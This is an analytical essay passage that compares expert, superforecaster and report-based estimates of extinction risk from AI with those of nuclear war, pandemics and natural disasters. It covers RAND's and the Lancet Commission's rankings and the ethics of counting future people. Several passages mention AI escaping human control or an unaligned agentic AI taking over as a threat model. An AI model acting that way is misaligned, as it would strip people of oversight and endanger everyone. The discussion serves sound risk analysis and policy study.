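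The estimate for the next invention is about 6% if 7 past inventions are counted as threatening, and about 0.6% if 80 are. Freitas-Groff's estimates from inventions cover almost the same range, from 0.61% to 6.33%. The result therefore depends mostly on which inventions are judged to have seemed threatening and on the imaginary half-catastrophe added to the record, and very little on observed evidence.

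Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps proposing the class that suits its case. Freitas-Groff admits that the choices are subjective but thinks some comparisons are clearly better than others. He also thinks it helps to see what a person must believe to reach a high or low figure. For example, most of the classes give less than a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who shares MIRI's view that the chance is above 90% has to rely on the argument about how such machines would behave, because hardly any past case supports a number that high.

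### Should such numbers guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. They said a trustworthy estimate needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for orbits. Forecasts of extinction from AI have neither, so they only express people's feelings as numbers. Forecasters also face no penalty for exaggerating a small risk, because forecasts of 1% and 0.01% will almost always look equally good afterwards. They also argued that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that a stranger's guess doesn't meet that standard.

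In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) similarly scorns the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep in mind.

Defenders of these estimates answer that a government is also making a choice when it does nothing, and that numbers let people see disagreements they would miss if everyone just said "unlikely". That is a good reason to state probabilities in an argument, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate enough to settle the argument.

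How accurate a risk estimate needs to be depends on the cost of the decision. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth, in a world of 8.2 billion people. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would save about 3.1 million lives on average, at roughly $3,200 each. At the experts' 3%, it would save nearly 25 million. The programme is a bargain at either estimate. At the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, it would save 27 lives, at about $370 million each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere.

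The tournament's participants reasoned similarly. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though they disagreed about the risk. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when FRI asked them, at the end, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the threats. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection has little force against measures like these, which most people would support across a wide range of beliefs.

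The difference between forecasts matters much more when a measure would also do serious harm. Suppose a long halt to AI development would halve the risk of extinction but delay medical advances that would have saved 50 million lives. If the risk is 0.38%, the halt would save about 16 million lives on average, less than a third of the number lost through the delay. If the risk is 3%, it would save about 123 million, more than twice the number lost. These sums leave out future generations, which would strengthen the case for a halt, and the chance that another country would continue development, which would weaken it. The right decision would depend on which group of forecasters to believe, and neither has a record on such questions that could justify choosing it over the other.

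## Reports that rank the threats side by side

Governments have to divide money and attention among threats whose probabilities nobody can settle. To help, two large studies assessed AI alongside older dangers. RAND examined six threats for the US government in 2024 but did not rank them overall. A commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet examined 17 in October 2026 and ranked two of them, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, above the others.

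### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe over the next 30 years. The agencies gave the work to RAND, whose report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

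The law defines an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction, according to The Honest Broker's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). This is narrower than the usual meaning, which includes permanent disempowerment. RAND's team still listed disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI.

Specialists in each threat estimated its likelihood and consequences where they could, identified what drives it, judged whether it would grow in the next decade, and rated the evidence. They chose not to focus on probabilities, which they could estimate for only some threats.

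| Threat | Likelihood | Next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemics | No figure | Rising | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
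| Asteroids and comets | A 3 km object every 10 million years | Steady or falling | Craters and telescope observations |
| Supervolcanoes | One super-eruption every 15,000 years | Steady or falling | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects |

The four rising risks all depend on what people do, unlike the two natural ones. But a rising risk can still be smaller than a steady one, so this pattern alone does not prove that human-made risks are larger.

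Even the asteroid figure is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected an estimate that a 5-kilometre asteroid hits every 6 million years, which is more often than RAND's team expected a smaller one to hit. For nuclear war, the range from negligible to over 80% is too wide to be much of an estimate, although people have studied that threat for decades.

AI is the only one of the six threats for which Willis and colleagues at RAND found little evidence of any kind. The lack of evidence doesn't mean the risk is small, but it affects what a government can sensibly do. The team recommended detailed plans for threats with adequate evidence and more research on the rest.

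Almost all their options for AI are meant to prevent a disaster. They include human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety rules exist. The team considered planning for recovery "not applicable" because nobody knows what an AI catastrophe would look like. By contrast, nobody has a credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, but governments can prepare warnings and evacuations.

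The team was probably too quick to dismiss recovery from an AI catastrophe. Food reserves, and power stations that people can run by hand, would help after many kinds of failure, even if nobody had predicted the details.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health published its report on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs a health research institute at the University of Washington.

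The commission measured threats in *disability-adjusted life-years* (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each threat, the commission compared a plausible best future with a plausible worst one and counted the expected difference in DALYs between 2025 and 2100, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. This difference measures how much health loss better policy could prevent. For comparison, COVID-19 caused about half a billion DALYs.

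In *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026), Kanem describes two of 17 threats, nuclear war and the malicious use of AI, as carrying a "non-zero risk of human extinction" this century. The other 15 include smoking, air pollution, natural pandemics and low educational attainment. Each is forecast to cause more than a billion DALYs. The table gives the published figures for four of the 17.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs by 2100 | Could cause extinction by 2100? |
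|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | No |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 billion | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 billion | Yes |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | No |

The figures for AI and nuclear war come from 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) ("The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity"). The figures measure lost health, so they do not support that title. By the same reasoning, obesity would be more than twice as likely as either threat to destroy humanity. Dockrill (2026) notes in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the figures cannot be added together, because several threats can harm the same person.

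The AI figure must already be discounted for the low probability of extinction. If AI killed all 8.2 billion people alive today and each lost 40 healthy years, the loss would be 328 billion DALYs, over thirty times the commission's figure.

Anderson reports that the commission took its odds of extinction from the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters put the risk from AI at about 0.4% and AI experts put it at 3%. The commission's report is therefore not independent evidence for those numbers. AI's rank depends heavily on which estimate is used. A 3% chance of losing 328 billion DALYs is an expected loss of 9.8 billion, slightly more than the figure for nuclear war. The superforecasters' unrounded 0.38% gives an expected loss of 1.2 billion, which would put AI below climate change unless smaller AI disasters made up the difference.

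*Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) gives the AI experts' figure as 10%, which matches neither group's figure in the tournament. Anderson's figures match the tournament's, so they are safer to use.

### Misuse, mirror life and asteroids

The commission's name for its AI threat refers to misuse by people, and most press accounts describe the threat as the use of AI to make biological weapons. This differs from the takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which machines act on their own. But the report does mention takeover. Cribb quotes a passage that lists "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence" as the final pathway to disaster.

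The name is therefore misleading, and the odds make it more so, because the tournament they come from asked about extinction caused by AI, whether or not anyone had misused it. A reader could easily take 3% as the chance that terrorists using AI will kill everyone, when many of the experts who gave that answer may have been thinking mainly of machines that escape control.

The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100. This is plainly right for asteroids but less obvious for supervolcanoes. RAND's rate implies a 1 in 200 chance of a super-eruption by then, which is higher than the chance superforecasters gave of extinction from AI. But humanity would probably survive the eruption. Even if it killed a billion people who each lost 40 healthy years, the expected loss would be 0.2 billion DALYs, well short of the billion the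 commission required.

Mirror life is also missing from the list, for a different reason. Murray said before publication that it was too early to include, according to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of a podcast interview. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the commission had nothing to measure. Nobody has made a machine that could take over the world either, but the commission relied on forecasters for that risk. Mirror life's absence reflects a lack of estimates, so it doesn't show that mirror life is safe.

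### Frequent disasters and rare ones

A threat's rank depends on what people count. If they rank threats by likelihood, a disaster that kills millions every few decades comes above one that would kill everybody but probably won't happen. If they rank threats by how many people a single event would kill, the order reverses.

Pandemics are an example of the frequent kind. An earlier Lancet commission gave a 23% chance of a pandemic that kills more than 25 million people within ten years, according to Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*. If the risk is steady, the yearly rate is

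**−ln(1 − 0.23) ÷ 10 = 0.026**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Over 75 years that comes to about two pandemics. At 25 million deaths each, the expected number of deaths, meaning the average over many possible futures, is about 49 million.

A hypothetical rare threat might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8.2 billion people by 2100. Its expected deaths would be 8.2 billion ÷ 1,000, or 8.2 million.

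| Measure | Repeated pandemics | Rare extinction threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one by 2100 | 86% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 49 million | 8.2 million |
| Chance of extinction | Almost zero | 0.1% |

The pandemics account for six times as many expected deaths as the rare threat, but they add very little to the chance of extinction. Expected deaths from the two would be equal if the rare threat had a chance of about 0.6%.

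Published estimates for AI fall on both sides of that line. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction gives 31 million expected deaths, fewer than the pandemics, while the experts' 3% gives 246 million. The superforecasters also expected some AI catastrophes that would kill at least a tenth of humanity without ending it. Including these raises their total to at least 45 million, nearly as many as the pandemics. A health minister who trusted the superforecasters could therefore reasonably treat AI and pandemics as about equally important, while somebody concerned only with extinction would rank AI far higher.

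### Counting people who are not yet born

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would prevent all the lives that could have followed.

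A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted another million, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion in all. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction now would then mean an expected loss of 100 billion of those future lives, about 2,000 times the loss from the pandemics.

When future people are counted, an extinction threat outranks the pandemics if its chance is above about 1 in 2 million, instead of 0.6%. Even asteroids would outrank them, at Ord's estimate of one in a million. But counting future people does not change how the extinction threats rank against each other, because it multiplies the harm from each by about the same number. AI would rank above nuclear war only if it were more likely to cause extinction or some other permanent loss.

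The Lancet Commission's measure, total DALYs, falls when fewer people are born, because people who are never born cannot fall ill. Dockrill reports that better education reduces the projected burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. Parfit would have counted at least some of those missing lives as a loss.

Many philosophers reject Parfit's step. Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making existing people happy, and that we should be neutral about creating more happy people, since someone who never exists is not deprived of anything. On this view, extinction is terrible because of what happens to those who die, and the 100 trillion are not counted. But most people think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony, which is hard to explain if possible people never count.

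Another objection is that tiny probabilities would decide everything. With 100 trillion lives at stake, a project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 100,000 lives. Nobody could check whether the risk had fallen by that much, so almost anyone could claim such a benefit for a favourite cause. These projects would then take priority over children who are certain to die of malaria without help.

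The size of the future is also a guess, and it depends on the risk itself. David Thorstad, the critic of instrumental convergence, has argued that people who consider extinction likely should expect a shorter future. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last about 10,000 years on average, and the 100 trillion births would shrink to 1 trillion. This weakens the conclusion but doesn't reverse it, because the rare threat would still be 20 times worse than the pandemics. Expecting 100 trillion births means believing that the danger will mostly pass, as Sagan hoped it would for civilisations that set limits in time.

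People can take the risk from AI seriously without settling any of this, because at the experts' estimate of 3%, AI would outrank the pandemics even if only people alive today counted. The dispute over future generations matters most for very small risks, which researchers find hardest to estimate.

### How one threat changes another

Both reports warn against treating the threats as separate. RAND's team thought one of AI's most significant effects could be to make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous.

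AI could change how often a false alarm leads to nuclear war. In the earlier example, each serious alarm had a 1 in 50 chance of doing so, and the yearly risk was about 0.5%. If governments relied on AI that gave officers less time to doubt a warning, and the chance rose to 1 in 25, the yearly risk would double. AI that compared several sensors and caught half the errors would instead halve it. Researchers are worried about the first possibility. Another side-by-side study, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, treats AI in military decision-making as one of its five major threats, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025).

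According to 凤凰网, Anthropic disclosed in a September 2026 report five cases from the previous nine months in which people used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. One user wanted help with a grant application to study mutations that might make the chikungunya virus spread more efficiently. Another was planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Scientists also do this kind of work to prepare for outbreaks, so the cases are evidence that AI can assist dangerous research, but not that the users were planning an attack.

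These connections make a ranking harder to interpret. If somebody used AI to design a plague that killed everyone, the Lancet Commission would count it as an AI catastrophe. RAND's team put engineered diseases under pandemics and treated AI as something that makes pandemics worse. The 2022 tournament asked about AI and engineered pathogens separately, so its participants had to decide where such a plague belonged. AI can therefore move up or down a list without any change in what people expect to happen.

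Policymakers may do better to ask how much AI changes the total risk from all threats, including those it could help reduce. AI could help researchers spot outbreaks earlier and design vaccines faster. It could also search telescope images for the roughly 14,000 near-Earth asteroids over 140 metres wide that nobody has found.

The tournament's figures give a rough idea of whether such benefits could make up for the added risk of extinction. The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear war, engineered pathogens, natural pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.09%. If AI removed all four dangers, that would offset less than a quarter of the 0.38% risk they assigned to AI itself. On the experts' figures, removing nuclear war and both kinds of pathogen would offset about half the risk they assigned to AI. Finding asteroids would offset very little, because the remaining risk from large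 ones is already so small.

The balance looks much better for AI if one counts expected deaths. Preventing half of the pandemics in the earlier example would save about 25 million people, not far short of the 31 million expected deaths from extinction at the superforecasters' estimate. People may also be able to get many of these benefits from systems too limited to take control of anything, without accepting the whole risk.

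Research on both AI's existential risk and its health benefits is thin. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of the studies on existential risk, 65% were negative about AI's effects, but 86% were conceptual, meaning that they offered arguments rather than data. Studies of AI and health were more positive, at 51%, but two-thirds of them were also conceptual.

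### Whether defences can keep up

Much of the risk from AI depends on whether it will help defenders as much as attackers. Koçak and colleagues analysed podcast guests' arguments about AI and compared the reasoning of Yann LeCun with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

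LeCun expects defences to improve along with attacks, as they have after earlier breakthroughs. If someone used AI to try to manipulate a person, the target's own AI assistant would be at least as clever and would block the attempt, as a filter blocks spam. He also expects new methods to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody would keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a fault for a century or more, while it kept changing itself and hostile people tried to exploit it. After an ordinary computer security failure, people can repair the damage and try again, but nobody could do so after an extinction.

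Each argument has a weak point. LeCun's historical examples are harms that people lived through, and the defence often came only after the damage. Spam filters improved because billions of unwanted messages did little harm while engineers learned to stop them. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee that people do not have against any other threat. Nobody can promise that there will never be a nuclear war, but governments still reduce the risk with fewer weapons and better warning systems. A single fault in an AI system would also have to get past every other barrier before it killed anyone.

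LeCun's argument is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A company can send everyone an improved software filter against manipulation within hours. But even if AI designs a vaccine against an engineered disease in a day, the vaccine still has to go through trials, factories and clinics, while an attacker's virus can spread without any of them.
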